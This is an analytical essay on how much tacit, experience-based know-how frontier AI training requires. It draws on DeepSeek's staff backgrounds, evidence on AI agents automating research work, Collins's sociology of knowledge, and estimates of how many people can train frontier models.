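DeepSeek spun out of High-Flyer in May 2023. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at Zhejiang University and never worked for a foreign laboratory, according to the usual accounts. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that nobody on the team behind the V2 model had returned from overseas. Most were new graduates, doctoral students close to finishing, or people a few years out of university.

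The most systematic check on this is *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study for the Hoover Institution at Stanford. Zegart and Johnston looked up the 223 names on DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. OpenAlex lists the institutions that authors gave on their publications, which allowed them to trace each person's affiliations in order. The Hoover Institution (2026) later extended the work to seven papers, including the one on V4, which DeepSeek released in April 2026.

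| | April 2025 study | June 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

In the first study, 31 of the 49 people with American experience had only one year of it. Zegart and Johnston also looked at the 31 people who appear on all five papers, whom they call the Key Team. Of the 28 they had data on, half had spent time outside China, including eight in the United States.

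Most of DeepSeek's authors had apparently never left China, but a large minority had, including many of the most central. That minority could have supplied the contact that Collins's finding requires, though some individual careers don't seem to fit this explanation.

- Zegart and Johnston list Liang himself as someone who moved repeatedly between China and the United States. The ChinaTalk interview describes his background as entirely local.
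- They report that Zhenda Xie spent eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, a society for optics researchers. College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?* traced the careers by hand and found that Xie took both degrees in China and was an intern at Microsoft Research Asia, the company's laboratory in Beijing.
- They connect Junxiao Song with South Korea. *Junxiao Song*, a profile on his former supervisor's website, says that he took his doctorate in Hong Kong.
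- Four authors appear never to have studied or worked in China at all, which would be strange for people who wrote papers at a company in Hangzhou.

The American institutions in the study also include a children's hospital, a fuel-cell manufacturer and a charity for infants, most likely because OpenAlex sometimes merges different people who have the same name, a risk with common Chinese names. Such errors usually add a foreign institution to someone's record, so the true share who trained only in China is probably higher than 55 percent. But OpenAlex also misses any job or internship that didn't lead to a publication, which tends to make the measured share too high.

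College Towns' search covered fewer people but is more reliable for each one. College Towns looked for the 18 core contributors to R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous, and found degrees for 12. All their degrees were from mainland China except Song's doctorate, which was from Hong Kong. Two researchers on a separate paper about images and text had foreign doctorates, one from Texas and one from Australia, and the one with the Australian doctorate had interned at Nvidia. A CNBC report carried by NBC Philadelphia also mentions several returnees with experience at Nvidia and Microsoft.

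Even perfect data on countries would not show whether new laboratories needed people from old ones. Zegart and Johnston wanted to know whether the United States is losing its lead in talent, so they recorded which countries people had been in. Testing Collins's finding requires data on whether those people had worked on a large training run. Zegart and Johnston's method would count ten years in an American chemistry department as American experience, but might not count a year at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing.

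Microsoft Research Asia is the best candidate for a link between DeepSeek and an older laboratory. Besides Xie, Daya Guo took a doctorate there jointly with a Chinese university, and Asia Times reports that one of its researchers supervised Yu Wu's doctorate. All three worked on DeepSeek's main models. Microsoft Research Asia was an excellent place to learn research, but nobody trained the largest language models there. No public source seems to identify anyone at DeepSeek who had trained such models at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

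Zegart and Johnston do make a good case that the team was less green than its reputation. The median member of the Key Team had 501 citations, against 338 for the authors of OpenAI's report on its o1 model. But they collected the figures in February 2025, when DeepSeek's own papers were already attracting citations, and the Key Team had by definition written five of them. The 2026 update accepts that the later rise in citations partly reflects DeepSeek's success. (It also gives the Key Team's earlier median as roughly 700 instead of 501, without explaining the difference.)

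### How DeepSeek could have learned

DeepSeek is probably the closest real case to a well-supplied team in which nobody has worked on a frontier run, but it had gained experience in other ways.

Some of DeepSeek's know-how came from the fund High-Flyer, which lent it some staff at the start. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu 2023), an interview with Liang, reports that the fund built a cluster of 1,100 chips and then, from 2021, one with about 10,000 Nvidia A100s. The staff had not trained a large language model, but they had kept thousands of chips working together for about two years.

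The rest came from practice on its own models. By the usual rule of thumb, the main pretraining runs took roughly this much compute:

| Model | Paper | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | January 2024 | 67 billion | 2 trillion | 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

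DeepSeek's V3 used only about four times as much compute as the company's first large model, and its two main design features had already worked in V2. One of these, a form of attention that needs much less memory, began as a young researcher's idea and took a team months to get working. DeepSeek reports that it saw no irrecoverable loss spikes while training V3 and never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. Three years earlier, Meta's OPT team had done so repeatedly. Better published methods and better chips explain some of the difference, but V3's smooth training is still hard to reconcile with the idea that newcomers can't learn this work by themselves.

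Publications clearly mattered. Liang said in 2023 that a company that only wanted to copy existing models could do so in a few attempts, using public papers and code. About eight months after DeepSeek was founded, its first large model beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on a range of tests. The literature on large models was better than what the laser builders had, and it came with code and finished models to compare against.

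A new laboratory might also learn from an existing model through distillation, which means training one model on text that a stronger model wrote. Some analysts suspected DeepSeek of doing this with ChatGPT, though Asia Times noted in early 2025 that nobody had published conclusive evidence. The same article reported that DeepSeek made R1 by distilling Qwen and Llama, but according to DeepSeek's own summary, it used R1 to improve smaller models from those two families. Distillation can transfer much of what a model can do, which would help most in post-training. But a developer can't learn from it how to keep a 671-billion-parameter model stable or divide it among chips, so it can't explain V3's smooth pretraining.

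DeepSeek's researchers may also have got useful advice from friends at other companies, which a database of careers would not show. Collins learned of the laser builders' telephone calls by interviewing people at every laboratory, and nobody has published anything similar for DeepSeek.

On the public evidence, DeepSeek shows that a laboratory can get close to the frontier without hiring anyone who has worked there, which refutes the strict form of the prediction. It doesn't refute the milder claim that experienced people save time and compute, which Liang seems to believe. He told Yu that a company with short-term goals is right to look for people with experience, and that ability matters more only in the long run. A year later he described the know-how his staff had built up as the company's real protection against rivals, because others could copy what it published.

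In July 2024 Liang also estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones, twice as much because their model designs and training methods were weaker and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. He said DeepSeek was working to close the gap. Cottier's figures for GPT-3 happened to give a similar penalty for inexperience. Both estimates are guesses, and Liang's includes the effect of secrets as well as skill.

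### Close behind in 2026

A laboratory that gets near the frontier once may not stay there. In January 2025, DeepSeek presented R1 as comparable to a version of OpenAI's o1 from the month before. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading models.

Liang attributed nearly all of the remaining gap with the US to a shortage of chips rather than know-how, according to minutes of a 2026 investor meeting. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that the minutes put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind, with computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. The minutes also claim that the company gets comparable results with about a twentieth of its American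 rivals' compute. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes. Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that the company suspended its next funding round days after the remarks spread online, but this doesn't settle whether the remarks are genuine. A founder seeking investment also has a reason to blame a shortage of chips rather than skill, because money can sometimes buy chips.

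In a longer transcript, also unconfirmed, translated by The Low Down (2026), Liang calls the shortage of AI talent a passing phase of two or three years, because companies train people quickly. But he says DeepSeek is behind in high-quality labelled data for post-training, where American companies started earlier, and that extra money would not speed things up much. Half of the company's core researchers were labelling data themselves. If that is accurate, DeepSeek is behind in post-training partly because it has had less practice, and it is again trying to catch up by doing the work rather than by hiring people who have done it.

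Moonshot has come closer still. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model but behind the leading American ones. Its successor, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a public text ranking, and *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* places it just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on many tests.

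K3's abilities were uneven, however. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it did significantly worse than the newest frontier models at tasks such as writing code to exploit software flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. A model that learned partly from other models' answers could be strong where those answers were easy to collect and weak elsewhere. Alternatively, Moonshot might have put less work into hacking. If distillation is the reason, K3's standing partly reflects the abilities of the models it learned from, and is weaker evidence of how well Moonshot's engineers can train a model without them.

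### The laboratories that failed

All five laboratories in the table succeeded, which is why so much is known about them. Journalists and researchers traced the careers of DeepSeek's staff after R1 became famous. Few people trace the careers of staff at a laboratory that spent its money on a mediocre model and then turned to something else.

Measuring the effect of experience requires counting failures as well as successes. Four of the five successful laboratories had veterans from leading companies, and one apparently did not. If eight laboratories with veterans and two without had tried, half of each group would have succeeded, and veterans would have made no difference to the success rate. If 20 laboratories without veterans had tried instead of two, only one in 20 would have succeeded, and the success rate with veterans would have been ten times higher. The five successes fit both cases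 equally well, so they can show that a laboratory without veterans is able to succeed, but they can't show how often this happens.

A fairer test would start from a list of every laboratory that had enough money and chips in 2023, before anyone knew the results. China would be a good place to try this. In an interview translated by ChinaTalk, the interviewer counted seven Chinese start-ups building large models in mid-2024, and Liang expected two or three of the other six to survive. The start-ups drew their staff from quite different places. KrASIA reports that Baichuan's founder brought his core team from the search company Sogou, and that StepFun's founder hired former colleagues from Microsoft Research Asia. Seven is a small sample, but it would include the companies that dropped out.

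## What changes when AI systems do the training work

DeepSeek's staff gained their experience by training their own models, and most other new laboratories hired people who already had it. AI systems could make laboratories less dependent on experienced people in two ways. A model can identify what experts do and describe it for newcomers. It can also do the work itself, so that nobody on the team has to learn the skill.

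### Putting experts' skill into words

The best test of the first possibility comes from school mathematics. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) examines how tutors reply to a young pupil's mistake. It uses an existing collection of 700 tutoring conversations, each with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. The collection's creators had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step method.

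Cho and colleagues showed 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking. It produced a list of eight steps. The researchers then recruited people online who had never tutored mathematics, randomly assigned them different guidance, and had each person reply to five pupils. The final sample was 456 people. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the novices' average score fell short of the experts'.

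| Guidance the novices received | Gap to the experts, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Rules GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| Rules GPT-4o inferred from the conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| The method from the expert interviews | 0.43 |
| Rules GPT-4o inferred from the conversations, with no limit | −0.09 |

The best set of rules narrowed the gap by 0.52 points more than the experts' own method did, or about three fifths of the original gap. But when GPT-4o had to fit rules from the same conversations into three steps, they did no better than the experts' method. Some of the experts' disadvantage may therefore have come from the format of their method rather than an inability to explain themselves.

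The advantage was also mostly in how caring the replies were, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's second step told tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60 percent of the replies written under its rules opened with something like "Great job". The experts' method listed encouragement as only one of ten strategies. This resembles what Collins called unrecognised knowledge. The experts did something that mattered without emphasising it, much as the laser builders used short leads, and anyone who had noticed it could have written it down in a sentence.

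Nobody measured whether the pupils would have learned more. Overall, eight experienced tutors ranked a sample of replies in much the same order as GPT-4o, but they agreed with it less about usefulness. The estimate of the smallest gap is imprecise, with a 95 percent range from −0.78 to 0.61, so the experiment does not show that the novices became as good as experts.

A laboratory could give its own records to a model in the same way. This should work better for diagnosis than for choosing recipes. A single large run can be interrupted hundreds of times, so the records contain plenty of material on diagnosis. They contain much less on choosing recipes, because a laboratory does only a few large runs a year and each result depends on many choices at once. Nobody seems to have published a test of this method on model training.

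A model can also ask people what they know. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to choose its own next steps. The agent questioned simulated employees, played by other language models, about a table of data, and used each answer to decide what to ask next and whom to ask. In 864 simulations, it recovered all the information about the table 94.9 percent of the time, sometimes without reaching the one specialist. The result suggests that a persistent questioner can find scattered knowledge, including details that people would not think to mention. But the simulated employees knew only facts that were already in words, so the result has no bearing on knowledge that people can't put into words.

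### Doing the work

The second possibility has much more evidence behind it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. This was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November report, found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

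These tasks leave out much of what an experienced engineer knows. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks in its earlier set are self-contained, while most real work draws on previous conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with the code. It therefore compares the models with a new hire or a freelance contractor. The models are very good by that standard, but an experienced engineer's advantage over a new hire comes mainly from context and tacit knowledge.

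Figures from inside the laboratories are lower. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-based forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google. Its ratios imply that the agents reach 80 percent reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

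Forty-six percent at about three hours and 80 percent at 12 minutes may seem hard to reconcile. METR fits its data with a logistic curve, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t the time a person would need, h the time horizon and β a measure of how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Both of the OpenAI figures fit this curve if h is about 2.1 hours and β about 0.6. The last two rows of the table extend the curve beyond the data.

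| Time a skilled person would need | Chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 50 minutes | 46% |
| 8 hours | 31% |
| 24 hours (three working days) | 19% |

Based on these numbers, the agents would sometimes finish several days' work alone but still fail one in five short jobs, which would be unusual for a human colleague. Someone who knows what a correct result looks like therefore has to check even the short jobs.

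The 27-hour horizon in METR's tests is about 13 times the two hours that fit OpenAI's figures. Missing context probably explains part of the difference, but differences between the models might too, and Naam acknowledges the objection that some of the jobs people gave the agents may have been impossible. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of tacit knowledge, though it suggests that success on self-contained tasks overstates what an agent can do in a working laboratory.

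The laboratories describe a similar division of labour. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but people still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up a system. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

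Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts that guess into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone.

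This is better evidence than the laboratories had offered before. METR (2026) had found in May that a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models was little help in judging the risk from automated research, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed. But even an accurate estimate of the speed-up would not show which skills the models have, because researchers who run twice as many experiments may progress faster while still making all the important choices themselves.

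### Collins's argument about machines

Collins has long argued that machines cannot acquire collective tacit knowledge, the kind that belongs to a community. Nobody can foresee how to write this knowledge down, so it cannot be programmed into machines, and they do not live in a society where they could pick it up. In his view, even a robot that could balance a bicycle would face a different kind of problem in traffic, where riding depends on local conventions.

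In his 2018 book *Artifictional Intelligence*, Collins predicted that no computer would become fluent in natural language, or pass a demanding test of whether it could be mistaken for a person, without taking a full part in human society. Language models have since become fluent by training on text that people wrote, and driverless taxis carry passengers through traffic in several cities. A machine can evidently acquire much collective knowledge from records of how people behave, without living among them.

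Collins partly revised his position in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024). He accepted that new AI systems handle language startlingly well and might keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet, but he still denied that this amounts to socialisation. Children first learn how to behave from the people around them, whereas a model learns from text first and has its behaviour corrected afterwards. He thought this helped to explain why models stated made-up claims as fluently as facts. He also allowed that future systems might acquire an equivalent of a child's upbringing if they could understand speech and recognise objects well enough.

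Other research by Collins suggests that a newcomer can learn a lot through language alone. After decades of talking to gravitational-wave physicists, he answered technical questions so well that most of the physicists who judged the answers could not tell his from a physicist's. He had never built a detector, but he had learned by spending time with the physicists, and he thinks machines lack that kind of contact.

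The relevant community in an AI laboratory is small and does much of its work in chat messages, code reviews and logs. An agent with access to these could see which alarms the team ignored, whose doubts turned out to be justified and how colleagues reacted to a bad idea. Collective knowledge may therefore be easier for a machine to pick up there than in a bakery. The agent would still miss private conversations, and it might struggle to tell which of the team's habits are good.

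METR's November tests included a small check on this, in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, and that the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Collins's argument would predict the first result, since "useful" here depends on the standards of a particular group. A simpler explanation is that developers have improved models in coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a program can check, and no program can check whether an evaluation is useful. METR could help separate the two explanations by giving the models its internal discussions of past evaluations. If the designs became much better, the models had mainly lacked information about the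 group's standards that was available in writing.

### Which training skills have AI systems taken over?

AI systems have gone further in diagnosing training problems than in choosing recipes. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs. That is a high rate for work that used to keep engineers on call, but noticing that a run looks wrong is easier than finding out why. If each of Llama 3's 419 unexpected interruptions had needed one such check, the agents would have failed about 88 at that rate.

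| Skill | What AI systems or other software have done | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a run | OpenAI's agents succeed at 79 percent of checks | Decide which oddities deserve an investigation |
| Finding a fault | Meta's tool usually finds the server behind a hang, and ChatGPT wrote a program that sorted OpenAI's crashes | Recognise new kinds of fault, and know when to change method |
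| Making code faster | Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested | Check the result, and handle jobs that depend on the rest of the system |
| Running small trials | OpenAI's agents carry out well-defined research tasks | Decide what to test |
| Choosing the final recipe | Formulas suggest learning rates and data mixtures | Choose among ideas, combine them and decide whether to scale up |

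The agents' abilities are uneven even within programming. OpenAI's agents failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. Some of this work resembles building training infrastructure, where engineers also have to divide a model among many chips. An agent that does well in METR's coding tests may therefore still struggle with a laboratory's own code.

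There seems to be no public test that compares a model's choice of recipe for a large run with an experienced team's choice. Such a test would be expensive at full size, but a cheaper version could use finished experiments. The organisers would show models, veterans and newcomers the small trials behind past decisions, then ask them to predict which recipe performed best at a larger scale. The results would have to be unpublished, and the organisers would need dozens of them to tell skill from luck.

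Lifland and colleagues forecast that, unless developers deliberately slow down, in 2027 a company will probably have AI systems so good at research that it would rather keep them than its human staff. If they are right, any list of the training work people still do will be out of date within about a year.

Until then, handing routine work to AI agents could make the remaining skill harder to learn. New engineers learn which alarms matter by dealing with many harmless ones, and an agent that handles the harmless ones takes away that practice. The weapons laboratories had a similar problem during the test pause that began in 1958, when older staff thought younger colleagues trusted the computer programs too much. AI laboratories get far more feedback, so any loss of skill should be slower and easier to notice.

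### Fewer veterans, or more skill in a few companies

A small team can already buy access to models that do much of this work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives an early idea of how much a better model helps. METR gave people eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

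This pilot is close to an experiment that would isolate the value of experience, but it varied the model instead of the people's experience, so it can't show whether a strong model helps newcomers more than veterans. If newcomers gain more, a team needs fewer veterans, but it's also possible that veterans gain more, perhaps because they can tell when the model is wrong, which would make each of them more valuable. METR could test this by recruiting both newcomers and veterans for each model.

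Heavy use of agents is also expensive. Udinmwen reports that researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on computing for coding agents. At that rate, four people would spend about $5.5 million in 60 working days, twice the cost of training Olmo 3's largest reasoning model. Most small teams would have to use agents much less.

The leading companies have stronger, unreleased models, and Mowshowitz quotes an observer who points out that they also give those models far more compute than outsiders can. If a company's internal model were six months ahead of the public ones, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would be about three times as long inside the company. Its agents could also learn from private logs of failed runs, which no outside team can buy. These logs would add what Collins calls concealed knowledge to whatever skill the models already have.

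The companies also guard what they learn about automating research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help rival developers move faster. Outsiders can therefore learn that research at Anthropic has sped up, but little about how to get the same result.

Both effects can happen at once because they apply to different goals. As public models improve, the amount of experience a newcomer needs to repeat what the leaders did two years ago falls every few months. But a newcomer who wants to catch up with the leaders has to compete with people who have more experience and better models.

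The balance could shift suddenly if a company released a model that could do most of the training work, or if someone stole one. A departing engineer takes only what one person remembers and can help one team at a time, while anyone with the model and enough chips could run many copies of it. Such a model would also weaken the case for uninvention, because the skill could survive in a file after the people who had it retired. Monitoring researchers would become a less reliable way to control who can train a frontier model. Whoever obtained the model would still need the compute for the training run and someone able to judge whether the model was doing the work well.

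## How many people can train a frontier model

Published estimates of how many people can train a frontier model range from a few dozen to tens of thousands, mostly because they count different groups. The low estimates cover people who could lead the whole effort, while the high ones include nearly everyone with the background to contribute. The difference matters because some proposed agreements on AI would have governments interview these people or track where they work, which is much easier with 150 people than with 50,000.

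### People who could lead the work

David Luan gave one of the lowest figures. He led research and engineering at OpenAI during the work on GPT-3, then ran Google's language-model effort, and in August 2025 was head of Amazon's AGI laboratory. In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, an interview for The Verge, Heath asked him how many people could plan and train an entire frontier model. Luan replied that he would trust "probably sub-150" people with a giant compute budget. He thought another 500 or so would be extremely valuable on a team that already had enough of the 150, and he agreed that the total was probably below 1,000.

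Luan did not explain how he arrived at 150. He was presumably guessing from people he had worked with or heard of, so the estimate is probably more accurate for American laboratories than for Chinese ones. Fewer people would also be trusted to train a frontier model than are able to. Few would have trusted DeepSeek's staff with a giant budget in early 2023, when apparently none of them had trained a large language model, but they finished V3 by the end of 2024.

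Another popular figure, a couple of hundred, comes from Naveen Rao, then head of generative AI at the software company Databricks. It seems to have first appeared in *The Fight for AI Talent* (Bindley 2024), published in the Wall Street Journal on 27 March 2024. In the passage, which the website OODA Loop reprinted, the reporter paraphrases Rao as saying there might be "only a couple of hundred people out there who are qualified". The figure covers people who had trained large language models from scratch, but also people who could help with problems such as hallucination, where a model makes things up. Someone can be good at reducing hallucinations without having managed a large training run.

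The figure has become simpler in retelling. Blaze Media's *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future. What do they want?* presents a similar phrase as a direct quotation from Rao and applies it only to training cutting-edge models. Rao may have said this on another occasion, but the article gives no source.

In The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024), published nine months after the Journal article, the interviewer asked Rao whether fewer than 1,000 researchers are capable of building a new frontier model, and he said yes. His answer is compatible with an estimate of a couple of hundred, but the interviewers suggested the ceiling of 1,000 to both Rao and Luan, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had proposed the number themselves. Rao also said that the supply of people who can build and run the infrastructure was growing, while looking for a top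 researcher was like looking for the basketball player LeBron James.

Other press figures are vaguer. Gulf Times' *OpenAI, Google, xAI vie for superstar AI talent*, a Reuters report, cites eight sources who put the number of elite AI researchers between a few dozen and around a thousand. Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025) mentions estimates that about 2,000 people can push the boundaries of language models and advanced AI research, but doesn't say who made them.

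People who build AI teams have a reason to describe their staff as rare. Rao had sold his start-up MosaicML to Databricks for $1.3 billion, and Amazon had hired Luan and most of the technical team at his start-up, Adept. Neither man offered a count that others could check, though both know the job market far better than most outsiders and may be right.

Experience training a model doesn't guarantee that the next run will be efficient, either. According to Newcomer's *DATABRICKS CEO ALI GHODSI*, Databricks spent about $20 million on the cluster for its 2024 model DBRX, but only $4 million of that paid for the run that produced the model. Most of the rest went on downtime and mistakes. The total was about five times the cost of the final run, the same ratio that Cottier assumed for four people with only a little experience. Hardware faults may have caused some of the downtime, but the case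 suggests that even a company with people on Rao's list can waste a lot of compute.

### Counting names

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes a broader approach and estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. The estimate reportedly started from 2,708 names on the author lists of six models. If so, nearly half of the 5,000 is an allowance for people the lists missed. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of AI that is much smarter than people at every intellectual task.

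Others can check and correct a list of names. But author lists include people who collected data or ran safety tests, and they can count a person twice if that person moves between companies. Companies also differ in whom they credit. Google's Gemini paper had 950 co-authors, while Reka had no more than five people working on pretraining. The lists are therefore a better measure of how many people large companies employ on their models than of how many a training run needs.

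Scher and colleagues also report a common belief that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. As a rough check, 31 of the 223 authors on DeepSeek's first five papers appeared on all five. If the same share of the 5,000 were equally central, the core would be about 700 people. Appearing on every paper is only a sign of importance, but 700 is close to Luan's total, which suggests that Luan disagrees with Scher and colleagues less than one would think from their headline figures.

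By one estimate, top AI conferences have about 70,000 attendees. This is a poor measure of how many people can train a frontier model, because it includes many students and specialists in other kinds of AI and leaves out engineers at secretive companies who never attend. It may be a better guide to how many people could learn the work fairly quickly. The same source gives figures for broader groups: about a million employees at relevant hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions of people with basic technical knowledge of AI.

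In a 2026 paper on verifying research restrictions, Scher put the number of researchers relevant to frontier development at "thousands or tens of thousands", and called tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. He based this on the 2025 figures, so it is a judgement about which researchers to include, not a new count.

| Estimate | Who it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Under 150 | People Luan would trust to direct a very large compute budget | One person's judgement |
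| A couple of hundred | People who had trained a language model from scratch or could solve certain hard problems | A reporter's paraphrase of Rao |
| Under 1,000 | Leaders and very valuable contributors | Luan's judgement |
| About 2,000 | People who can advance language models and AI research | Unnamed estimates in Fortune |
| About 5,000 | Technical staff of top AI companies | Scher and colleagues, reportedly from author lists |
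| Thousands or tens of thousands | Researchers relevant to frontier development | Scher, drawing on the 2025 figures |
| About 70,000 | Attendees at top AI conferences | An attendance estimate |

Researchers could improve on the low figures by separately asking several experienced leads to name everyone they would trust with a large run. Suppose two leads each name 100 people and 60 names appear on both lists. If the lists were independent, the group would number about 100 × 100 / 60, or 167. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish in a lake. The true number would probably be higher, because both leads would tend to name the same famous people and miss the same obscure ones. Asking leads in different countries would reduce this bias.

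### How fast 150 could become 800

Any such count goes out of date. Suppose that people learn to lead a training run only by working with someone who has done it, and that the group grows by a net 40 percent a year. After t years, the 150 people have become

N = 150 · 1.4ᵗ.

This gives 210 people after one year, 412 after three and 807 after five. If Luan was right in August 2025, there would already be about 230 by December 2026.

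The 40 percent growth rate is invented but not extravagant. The number of experts would grow that fast if every two experts trained one new expert a year and one expert in ten left the field each year. Luan said that some of the best people in AI had started only three or four years earlier. If training takes three years, each expert would need an average of about two trainees at any time. Luan recommends something similar, surrounding junior staff with "a couple of folks who have already learned all the lessons".

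A shortage of places to practise could slow growth in the number of people who can train a frontier model. Luan expects more people to be able to do valuable work, but he expects places on the best-funded projects to stay somewhat limited. In ordinary software, one engineer can build the save button while another works on cloud storage, but in training a model, he said, "every decision you take interferes with every other decision", so a project soon gets worse as it adds people. If newcomers can learn only by taking part in large runs, the number of runs limits how many can learn.

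Assuming that skill passes only by contact lowers the estimate, and DeepSeek is good evidence that this assumption is too strict. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* mentions that know-how can spread through gossip and job moves, but also that researchers can rebuild a leading laboratory's methods from public information. Its example is a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

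Even a few self-taught people would make a large difference. If 50 people a year taught themselves and then trained others at the same rate, the total after five years would be about 1,350 instead of 807. Of the roughly 540 additional people, 250 would have taught themselves and the rest would have learned from them.

### Few complete engineers, many complete teams

Asking how many people can train a frontier model also assumes that one person has to know everything. Suppose instead that a run needs eight skills: preparing data, designing the architecture, running the cluster, diagnosing faults, planning small experiments, post-training, evaluation and choosing the final recipe. Each engineer has each skill with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that a team of n engineers has every skill at least once is

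P = (1 − 0.7ⁿ)⁸.

The term 0.7ⁿ is the chance that nobody on the team has a particular skill. Subtracting it from one gives the chance that somebody does, and raising the result to the eighth power gives the chance that the team has all eight skills.

| Team size | Chance of covering all eight skills |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 20 | 99% |

Only about one engineer in 15,000 would have all eight skills, so a pool of 5,000 engineers would have a 72 percent chance of containing nobody with all eight. But if those 5,000 were split at random into 250 teams of 20, about 248 of the teams would cover every skill.

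The real numbers depend on whether the same people tend to have several of the skills. Someone who can diagnose faults is probably more likely than average to understand the cluster, which makes engineers with all eight skills, and teams that cover all eight, more common. In the extreme case, the same 30 percent of engineers have all eight skills, and a team of five has an 83 percent chance of including at least one of them.

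One rare skill has the opposite effect. Luan's 150 people are three percent of the 5,000 technical staff. Suppose that only three percent of engineers can choose the final recipe, while the other seven skills are as common as before. The chance that a random team of 20 has all eight skills then falls from 99 to 45 percent. Companies would search for the missing person rather than hire at random, but if every team needed ten of the 150, there would be enough for only 15 teams worldwide.

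Luan's figure matters most if the people who make the final decisions are hard to replace. Lambert's observation that laboratories seem unable to enlarge this group suggests that they are, though luck may account for part of their reputation. A team also needs more than one person with each skill so that engineers can sleep during a three-month run. Meta's trouble with Llama 4 suggests that a laboratory can have all the skills and still fail to combine them.

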